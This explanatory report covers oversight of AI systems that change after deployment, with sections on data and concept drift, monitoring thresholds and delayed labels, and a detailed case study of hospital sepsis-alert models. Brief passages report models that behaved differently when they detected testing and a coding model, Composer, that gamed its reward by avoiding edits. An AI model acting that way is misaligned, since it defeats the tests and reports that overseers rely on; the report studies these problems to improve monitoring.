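# Oversight of AI systems that change after deployment: monitoring, adversarial testing and explainability in large organisations

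## How AI systems change after deployment, and three ways to oversee them

Banks, hospitals and software companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to predict which borrowers will default, to warn of illness, and to write text and computer code. Each system is built around a model, a program that learns its behaviour from patterns in training data. Before an organisation deploys a system (puts it into use), staff or outside experts usually test it, and a manager, a committee or a regulator approves it based on the results. Many are adaptive AI systems, meaning that their behaviour changes after deployment through learning, retraining, a new version, or changes to their prompts, tools or data.

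Much of the oversight of these systems consists of three practices. Continuous monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system in use, with limits that trigger a review or an action. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. Explainability is the ability to say, in terms the recipient can use, why a system gave a particular output.

### Five kinds of change

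*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) uses "adaptive" more narrowly than this report does. It separates static systems, such as credit scores that apply fixed relationships between income, payment history and risk, from adaptive ones, such as trading platforms that revise the relationships they use as new data arrive. It counts many generative models (models that produce text or code) as static because they do not update during use. This is correct for the model itself, but people use a whole system, which can behave differently from one week to the next even if the model inside it has not changed.

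The clearest case is a model that learns from live use. Cursor, which sells a code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into a reward signal. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, tests the result, and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. Cursor had earlier used the same approach on a model that suggests code as the programmer types. Releasing a version of that model and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

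Scheduled retraining is more common. Engineers train a new model on recent data at fixed intervals and replace the old one. The payments company Stripe began training its card-fraud model nightly, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. At the slow end, one forecasting service's published *Model Retraining Schedule* calls for a new model every three months, or after a significant change in the market. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the choice of interval as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of an outdated model's mistakes.

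Retraining a model on a fixed schedule may work better than retraining it only when an alarm detects a problem. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in simulated streams of data. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, scheduled retraining beat two kinds of alarm after abrupt and gradual changes, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. The alarms did better only when conditions kept switching back and forth. The study used a simple linear model and assumed that true outcomes arrive immediately, an assumption that should, if anything, have helped the alarms.

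A third source of change is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer (the organisation that uses the system) often rents its model from a provider and reaches it over the internet. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a hosted language model can change while its name and address stay the same. Ordinary software components, by contrast, carry version numbers and change when the customer installs an update.

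Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its next token. A large, sudden shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers, about 0.9 per endpoint per year, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they watched. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software, so the 37 are changes in behaviour whose cause is unknown. The check costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could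 reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs.

Then there are changes to what surrounds a frozen model: its instructions, tools, memory and data. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an unusually detailed account of three such changes to its coding agent in spring 2026:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before answering. It reversed this on April 7 after complaints.
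- On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) limiting the length of replies. It removed the line on April 20.

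The memory bug got past human and automated code review and several layers of tests. Multiple weeks of internal testing measured no decline from the prompt line. A 3% drop showed up only after users complained, in one of a broader set of tests. Unauthorised people can also change prompts. Chauvin and colleagues note three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees.

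Finally, a system can stay the same while the conditions it operates in change. Fraud against Stripe's customers once consisted mainly of purchases with stolen cards. By about 2023, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, it had become a mix that included rapid card testing, in which criminals run many payments to learn which card numbers work. A fraud model that nobody had updated would have kept giving the same output for the same input, but it would have been wrong more often. Strictly speaking, such a system has not adapted, but its overseers face the same problem with less warning, because there was no release or configuration change to notice.

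### What an approval still covers

A test result holds only for the version, configuration and data tested. Each of the five changes alters at least one of these. At Composer's fastest pace of release, a monthly committee would examine about one version in 140.

Pre-launch tests have weaknesses even for a system that does not change after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several. Controlled test settings leave out much of what real users do. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

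Deployers can repeat their tests at every change, and *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block an update until it passes. These gates help a good deal when the deployer controls the update, but they can't stop a silent change by the vendor unless the deployer has some way to notice it. They also miss any problem the tests don't cover, as the Claude Code episode showed. Anthropic's response included broader tests for every prompt change and gradual rollouts. Gates also don't help when the world changes around the model, because there is no update to block.

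### Data drift and concept drift

The world can change in two main ways, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose 4% of a lender's salaried applicants default, compared with 12% of its self-employed applicants. When the lender tests its model, 80% of applicants are salaried and the rest are self-employed, so the overall default rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%. The model has learned both rates correctly. For simplicity, the lender accepts everyone and uses the model only to set prices.

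In the first scenario, the lender starts advertising to freelancers, and the self-employed share rises from 20% to 50%. The default rate rises to 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%. This is data drift, a change in a system's inputs from those it was built or tested on. The model still predicts the right rate for each applicant, so its average prediction also rises to 8%.

In the second scenario, the mix stays at 80 to 20, but mortgage costs jump and salaried borrowers begin to default 7% of the time. Defaults again reach 8% (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 12%). This is concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to the outcome being predicted. The model still predicts 5.6%, so the lender underprices most of its loans.

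With X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, data drift (or covariate shift) is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) give medical examples of both in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Data drift occurs when a hospital's patient population shifts, and concept drift occurs when a new clinical guideline alters what usually happens to patients with the same record. They define each type of drift as a change in one of these probabilities while the other stays constant, but real events often change both.

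In this example, the less harmful drift is easier to detect. A monitor that checks only the inputs would raise an alarm about the freelancers, where the model is fine, but would miss the second scenario, where the model is failing. Better software can't fix this, because if the distribution of the inputs hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of any statistic computed from them alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites two works from 2024 that reach the same conclusion, one of them a benchmark evaluation of drift detectors.

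Two experiments on the same public set of about 590,000 card transactions support both parts of this point. Dasari split the data at the midpoint and found that 190 of 428 input variables had shifted, without any consistent loss of accuracy. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected artificial drift into the data. Monitors that did not use true outcomes detected every case in which the inputs changed, but missed the concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Although that drift was artificial, fraudsters have a reason to produce the same kind, since they do best when their payments look like other people's.

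### Baselines, thresholds and late outcomes

To detect concept drift, someone has to compare predictions with what happened. This requires a baseline, a threshold and outcome labels. A baseline is the fixed reference performance or data against which later measurements are compared. A threshold is how far a measurement must depart from the baseline to trigger a review or an action. An outcome label is the true result against which a prediction is checked, such as whether the borrower defaulted or whether the merchant marked the payment as fraudulent. This result is often known only later.

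Dolin and colleagues write the rule as a statistical test. Let M₀ be performance at approval, M₁ performance now, and τ the largest loss the organisation will accept. The alarm should sound when the data give good evidence that M₀ − M₁ > τ. Suppose a lender approved a model that classified 90% of loans correctly, and will tolerate a loss of 3 percentage points. With 200 loans a month, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a reading of 87% could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 loans, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and the same reading is unlikely to be due to chance. Small deployers therefore wait longer for the same certainty, as does anyone who wants separate figures for a subgroup. Subgroup figures matter because an average can hide a decline among one group of patients or borrowers.

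The baseline for comparison has to stay fixed as the system changes. If engineers compare each new version only with its predecessor, a loss of 0.2 points seems harmless each time, but after fifty such losses the system is 10 points worse than the approved version.

A threshold that is too loose delays the alarm, while one that is too tight produces so many false alarms that staff stop looking. On the card-fraud data, where only 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, Dasari found that in 51 of 54 settings a standard change detector used up all its allowed retrainings on false alarms before any drift had begun. Financial firms commonly use a threshold of 0.2 on an index of how far the distribution of inputs has moved. Solozobov criticises this rule of thumb for having no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

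Outcome labels are usually the hardest part because they arrive late. Solozobov calls the wait the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for medical predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that handles 300 cases a day, so even a one-month wait means 9,000 further cases before the first outcome comes back. The classifier's precision (the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. An alarm set to go off when precision dropped by more than 5% worked promptly when labels were instant and lagged when they took a week. With delays of months to years, which are realistic in mental health, it never went off before the simulation ended.

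One workaround is to estimate current accuracy from the model's own predicted probabilities, which requires no labels. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the loans it gives a 5% chance of default do default. Solozobov points out that concept drift destroys calibration, and the estimate then tends to be too high. In the mortgage scenario, the method would treat the predicted 5.6% as correct and show no problem with the model.

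### What each practice can find

Continuous monitoring checks whether the system still works as well as it did. Red teaming tests what someone could make it do, and explainability methods are used to find out why it gave a particular output. One practice does not substitute for another, as can be seen if the same lender now uses its model to decide who gets a loan.

Monitoring detects the rise in defaults among salaried borrowers from 4% to 7% once enough loans have matured. A red team would probably miss it, because the rise doesn't come from anyone trying to trick the model. Explanations of individual decisions wouldn't reveal it either. They would still accurately show that the model relied on income and payment history, even though the model no longer matches how borrowers behave.

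A red team finds that an applicant can split one large request into two small ones, submit them on the same afternoon and have both approved, because the model scores each request on its own. If no real applicant has tried this yet, the monitoring data will not show it. The explanations will not reveal it either, because each approval has a sensible explanation.

Explanations can reveal errors in individual decisions. For example, a lender might tell a woman that it refused her a loan mainly because of a past bankruptcy. She has never been bankrupt, but her credit file contains a record belonging to someone with the same name. Monitoring would miss the error because one refusal among thousands barely changes the averages, and because she never gets the loan, the lender has no record showing that she would have repaid it. A red team attacking the model would also miss it, since the model processed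 the incorrect file correctly. Stripe has offered merchants similar explanations since 2020, showing which features counted against a declined payment, such as how many cards people had previously used from the same internet address. A high number may indicate that a criminal is testing stolen cards, or it may have an innocent cause that the merchant knows about but that is not in the model's data.

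The practices overlap somewhat, and monitoring sometimes detects the kind of problem a red team would look for. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Over successive versions, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was falling, and changed the reward. The tests each version had to pass before release apparently did not detect the problem.

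### How mature the methods are

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues (March 2026), gives the broadest account of how far monitoring has come. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies (33 attendees), one for invited specialists from universities, companies and civil society (26), and one for members of NIST's AI Consortium (157). These figures add up to 216, but the document elsewhere gives a total of over 250 and mentions about 200 outside experts. Meanwhile, the staff reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and reaching 87 by following citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the staff revised their draft categories in response to attendees' comments, ending with six.

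| Category | Question | A difficulty that attendees or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Setting baselines and thresholds; detecting drift |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
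| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Models that behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Rules that keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop statements, while the reverse was true of human factors. Rao and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers have neglected human factors.

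Overall, they found that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but that best practices, validated methods and common terms remain immature. Attendees reported that organisations often don't know what to measure, who should measure it, or what to do when they find an anomaly. They also raised concerns about cost and a shortage of qualified staff. Attendees mentioned red teaming and explainability only in passing. One asked how to balance automated testing against human red teaming, and others wanted explanations of behaviour so that they could trace a harm to its cause.

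This is good evidence of what practitioners believe they lack, but weaker evidence of how often any given problem occurs, because the staff worked from notes of unrecorded meetings and did not survey deployers at random. The literature review stopped at June 2025. Because the work focused on generative AI, the findings apply better to chatbots than to credit-scoring models, for which banks have had formal validation routines for years.

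The term "monitoring" is loosely defined. NIST counts any type of measurement after deployment as monitoring, whether or not anyone repeats it or attaches a threshold to it, and one attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A sensible monitoring interval depends on how quickly the system changes and how quickly outcome labels arrive. Measuring a loan model's accuracy every hour would add nothing, because accuracy depends on defaults that take months to appear. A fraud model retrained every night needs some check every day, even if the labels for yesterday's payments are still weeks away.

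## Hospital sepsis alerts: monitoring a prediction model in use

Sepsis is a condition in which the response to an infection damages the patient's own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so many hospitals use software that tries to predict sepsis. This software is hard to monitor, even though a hospital usually learns within days whether a patient has developed sepsis, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The difficulty arises mostly because the outcome label depends on what doctors do, which the software is meant to change.

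### From score to alert

The American company Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to order tests and read results. Older sepsis warnings often relied on a short checklist of signs of inflammation, the SIRS criteria. Pregnancy or labour can also cause patients to meet these criteria, according to Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*. In 2018 Epic released a statistical alternative, the Epic Sepsis Model. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Every hospital received the same weights, which Epic had derived from the pooled records of three health care organisations.

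Every 15 minutes (every 20 in at least one installation of version 1), the model automatically takes the latest data from each patient's record, such as laboratory results and medications, and produces a new score from 0 to 100. The score ranks patients by risk but is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert. For version 1, Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Two public hospitals in Houston set it at 6, and there the alert is an interruptive pop-up that appears only when a doctor or nurse opens the patient's chart.

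### Outside tests of version 1

Hundreds of hospitals installed version 1 of the model. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an outside test in which it performed poorly. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value, or PPV), as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

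Both figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more cases but adds false alerts. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.63, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

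According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic disputed the findings on the grounds that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently from the model, and had overlooked two published studies. Later work gave some support to the objection about definitions. The objection about calibration is awkward for Epic, because it implies that a hospital should not rely on the model before adjusting it locally. Epic gives customers a tool for testing the model on their own patients, but with version 1 they could change only the threshold, not the weights.

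A more basic problem was that version 1 performed poorly before clinicians suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, and evaluated the model in three ways. Its AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded every score that came after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

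In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent performance came from detecting that a doctor was already treating the patient, and an alert at that point gives the doctor no new information.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found the same weakness across 145,885 visits to the two Houston emergency departments in 2023. When they counted only sepsis that occurred within six hours after an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

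### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees combined, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. A hospital can tune the model on data from its own past patients. At Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the northeastern United States, Epic specified the design and the inputs. Staff there matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023.

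Two hospitals that have each tuned version 2 run different models under the same name, so good results at one are weak evidence that the other's model works well. Hospitals also adopt new versions at different times. The Houston hospitals switched on version 1 in December 2022, the month after version 2 came out. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

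*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test of version 2. It covers 227,091 emergency visits or hospital stays (both called "stays" from here on) at four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia, and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each health system had tuned the model before putting it into use. The researchers collected data from the day the model went live, for between two months (Emory) and almost a year and a half (Oregon). Sepsis occurred in 7,401 stays, or 3.3%.

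All four systems had used version 1 for their alerts. After they switched the alerts to version 2, version 1 kept running silently, calculating scores that nobody was shown. The researchers could therefore compare both versions on the same patients, using the same definition of sepsis. If they had compared version 2 with older results for version 1, they could not have told whether an improvement came from the model or from a change in the patients.

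They compared the sites at a sensitivity of 0.60, using for each site the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of its sepsis cases. The table also gives specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
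| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 0.60 sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14. But a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

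Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better on infections that patients already have when they arrive than on those that begin in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The Michigan and Oregon data also came only from large referral hospitals, whose patients are sicker and stay longer. A check by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group for which the model did markedly worse than expected from the group's sepsis rate.

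The sensitivity of 0.60 leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that hour when no blood count is available, as they are too erratic. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, an alert set at 14 would precede sepsis in about 42% of cases (0.60 × 0.70).

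### How a change in patients degrades the alerts

The model can have a PPV of 0.13 despite an AUROC of 0.82 because sepsis is rare. With Michigan's figures (4.1% sepsis, sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.83), the model would flag about 1,876 of 10,000 stays, and only 246 of those would involve sepsis.

- 410 patients have sepsis. The model flags 60% of them, which gives 246 true alerts and 164 missed cases.
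- 9,590 patients do not have sepsis. The model wrongly flags 17% of them, which gives about 1,630 false alerts.
- Of about 1,876 alerts in total, 246 are right, or 13%.

Now suppose the share of patients with sepsis falls to 1.8%, MetroHealth's rate, perhaps because the hospital has opened a clinic for minor injuries. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model now flags 108 of the 180 patients with sepsis and about 1,669 of the 9,820 without it, so only 6% of its alerts are right. Nurses used to see fewer than seven false alerts for each true one, and now they see more than fifteen.

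The model has not changed, and it is as good as before at separating patients with sepsis from those without it. Its AUROC would stay the same, because AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would miss the change, although its staff would notice it on every shift. This is concept drift as well as data drift, because the same score now corresponds to a lower chance of sepsis, even though sepsis itself is no different.

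MetroHealth's actual PPV was 0.20, because its specificity was 0.96. When a condition is rare, a difference of a few percentage points in specificity can change the PPV a lot. Specificity can also vary with the patients. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2's AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all intensive care patients look ill, so those with sepsis are harder to pick out.

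Such a shift happened in the first months of COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Yet alerts from version 1 rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

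The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so sicker patients may have partly justified the extra alerts. However, a hospital can count alerts per patient without knowing which patients had sepsis, and one that tracked this count daily could have seen the rise as it happened.

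### Counting patients or counting alerts

The figures so far count one prediction per hospital stay, but the model makes a new one every 15 minutes. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. To count by stay, researchers take the patient's highest score, or the first to cross the threshold, and check whether sepsis followed. But nurses have to respond to alerts one at a time, and need to know whether the current alert means the patient will soon be septic.

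Version 2 looks much weaker by that standard. Wong and colleagues also counted every score separately and found that staff would have to assess between 21 and 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and between 24 and 69 to find one followed by sepsis within four hours.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 by stay and by prediction, using 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston that was running it silently and without local tuning. The AUROC was 0.86 by stay, with six false alerts for each true one, and 0.62 by prediction, with 24.

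They argue that counting by stay overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For other patients they had used the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays were short, which left little time for a false alarm (the median was under five hours, against almost seven days for patients with sepsis). They acknowledge that their alternative depends on the choice of time window. The low result may also be partly due to a lack of tuning, since Mass General Brigham's tuned version reached 0.84 with a similar window.

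Hospitals often reduce the alert load by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour mute cut the number of alerts substantially but did not make them more accurate. At Tufts, the same mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because a false alarm soon after admission silenced a later alert that would have been right. Testing the model alone will not show this effect, so a monitoring plan has to include measurements of the alerts that staff receive.

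### Outcome labels that depend on doctors

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis. Researchers apply a definition to the records, and there are several. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in 2024 and checked the same scores against three of them:

- **Sepsis-3**, which researchers use most and on which the hospital had trained the model, found 5,832 cases. The AUROC was 0.89.
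- **SEP-1**, which the US government uses for hospital quality reporting, found 2,366 cases. The AUROC was 0.94.
- **Adult Sepsis Event**, designed for public health surveillance, found 3,881 cases. The AUROC was 0.85.

The ranking also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gave the best AUROC, but its PPV was only 6.8%, compared with 11.4% for Sepsis-3, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms under each definition. A hospital that changed its definition between two reviews could record a large rise or fall in performance even if neither the model nor the patients had changed. The baseline therefore has to include the definition. The 2021 figure of 0.63 used a SEP-1-based definition and the 2026 figures of 0.82 to 0.92 used Sepsis-3, so they are not directly comparable. The silent run of version 1 is much better evidence of improvement than that comparison.

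Version 2's accuracy seems to depend less on scores produced after doctors already suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores produced after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The median alert on a true case came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores produced after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those produced after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

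Treatment causes a harder problem, because it can prevent the sepsis that would have shown an alert was correct. In the example of 10,000 stays with 246 true alerts, suppose prompt treatment stops 100 of those patients from ever meeting the criteria for sepsis. The records then show 310 cases instead of 410, and 146 true alerts instead of 246. Measured PPV falls from 13% to 8%, and measured sensitivity from 60% to 47%. A hospital that relied on these figures alone might withdraw a model that had helped prevent 100 cases of sepsis.

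Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, review the possible remedies. A hospital could withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure accuracy there. This gives a clean measurement but becomes hard to defend once staff rely on the alerts. The hospital could instead track deaths or other outcomes, but these also change with the seasons and with other treatments, and they may fail to improve because staff ignore a good model. Adding treatment as an input can make matters worse, because treated patients tend to be sicker and the model learns to associate treatment with higher risk.

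They propose estimating how many cases the alerts prevented and adding them back. The estimate combines how much more often clinicians have given the treatment since the model arrived with how much the treatment reduces the risk for patients who get it. In the example, the corrected PPV is (146 + 100) ÷ 1,876, or 13% again. In simulations, the correction recovered the true figures. Without it, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, sensitivity was about 40% too low and PPV about 65% too low.

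The correction requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. That estimate must account for every factor that influences both who receives the treatment and how they fare, and no test can confirm that all of these factors have been included. So far, the correction also covers only models that make a single prediction per patient, so it does not apply to the Epic model as hospitals use it.

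Alerts can bias the labels in the other direction too. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ trouble has another cause, the records will show a case of sepsis that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found that the sepsis rate at each site stayed close to its historical level after the switch, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because prevented cases could offset spurious ones. Version 1 had also been alerting staff before the switch, so the historical rate was subject to the same influence.

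A silent run before launch avoids both biases, at least for the new model, because nobody acts on its scores. Duke Health makes this one of four phases in its oversight of clinical algorithms, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. A silent run is possible only until the alerts go live. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

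### A monitoring programme at a large health system

Stanford Health Care, a large academic health system in California, has published the framework it uses to monitor its AI systems. The framework, described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025), divides the measures into three groups. The sepsis examples below are illustrative and do not come from Stanford.

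System integrity covers whether the software is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes in the surrounding computer systems have disrupted it. If a laboratory renamed its blood count and the results stopped reaching the sepsis model, version 2 would still produce scores because it accepts missing values, and bedside staff would have no reason to suspect a fault. A check on the share of missing inputs would reveal the fault the same day.

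Monitoring performance means checking whether the system stays accurate as medical practice changes and the input data change with it. For a sepsis model, this involves tracking positive predictive value, sensitivity and the number of alerts, using the same definition of sepsis throughout.

Impact covers whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients. An accurate model can still be useless, for example if its alerts arrive after treatment has begun. Evidence of impact is scarce for the Epic model. Dutta and colleagues know of one study suggesting that it improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on version 1. They doubt the size of the effect because the study identified patients from billing codes, and heightened attention to sepsis may have led staff to record more mild cases. That would lower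 the death rate even if no more patients survived.

At Stanford, each system's monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review the results, who must act if the results change, and what that person should do. The same approach applies to older prediction models and to generative AI. Reviews inform decisions to update, modify or decommission a system, and the framework requires specific action when a system does not behave as intended. Deciding the response in advance matters because the people who run a model often have reasons to keep it. Keyes and colleagues report that conflicting priorities, different definitions of success, and the cost for health systems with fewer resources make the programme difficult to carry out.

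How often to review a model depends partly on the number of cases. Mass General Brigham had about 240 sepsis cases a week under Sepsis-3, enough for Dutta and colleagues to calculate the AUROC weekly. They detected no drift in five and a half months. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had about four cases a week between them, so a weekly figure for those two would be mostly noise. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a 2026 review, treats monitoring as a permanent service with its own staffing needs. It reports that UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, combines dashboards with a weekly review and tracks whether staff are using the software it pays for.

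The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, describes hospitals that give each model three owners: a clinician who knows how staff use it, a data scientist who can interpret its results, and an IT specialist who keeps it running. Many hospitals have nothing so formal. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, quotes a chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre who recalled that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything." The centre began by checking each model once a year. On that schedule, the surge in alerts of spring 2020 could have gone unexamined until the following winter, unless the nurses had complained.

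## Medical devices: approving updates before they are made

In the United States, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a medical device, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI. Few of these keep learning in use, because manufacturers generally lock the model after authorisation. A significant change normally requires a new submission.

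Which changes need review depends on how the device reached the market. Many devices arrive through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. These devices need a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule for devices that need full premarket approval is broader and covers any change affecting safety or effectiveness. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of device that have no predicate.

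These rules suit a device that changes every few years. A manufacturer that retrained its model every three months could face four submissions a year, and might reasonably leave an outdated model in place instead.

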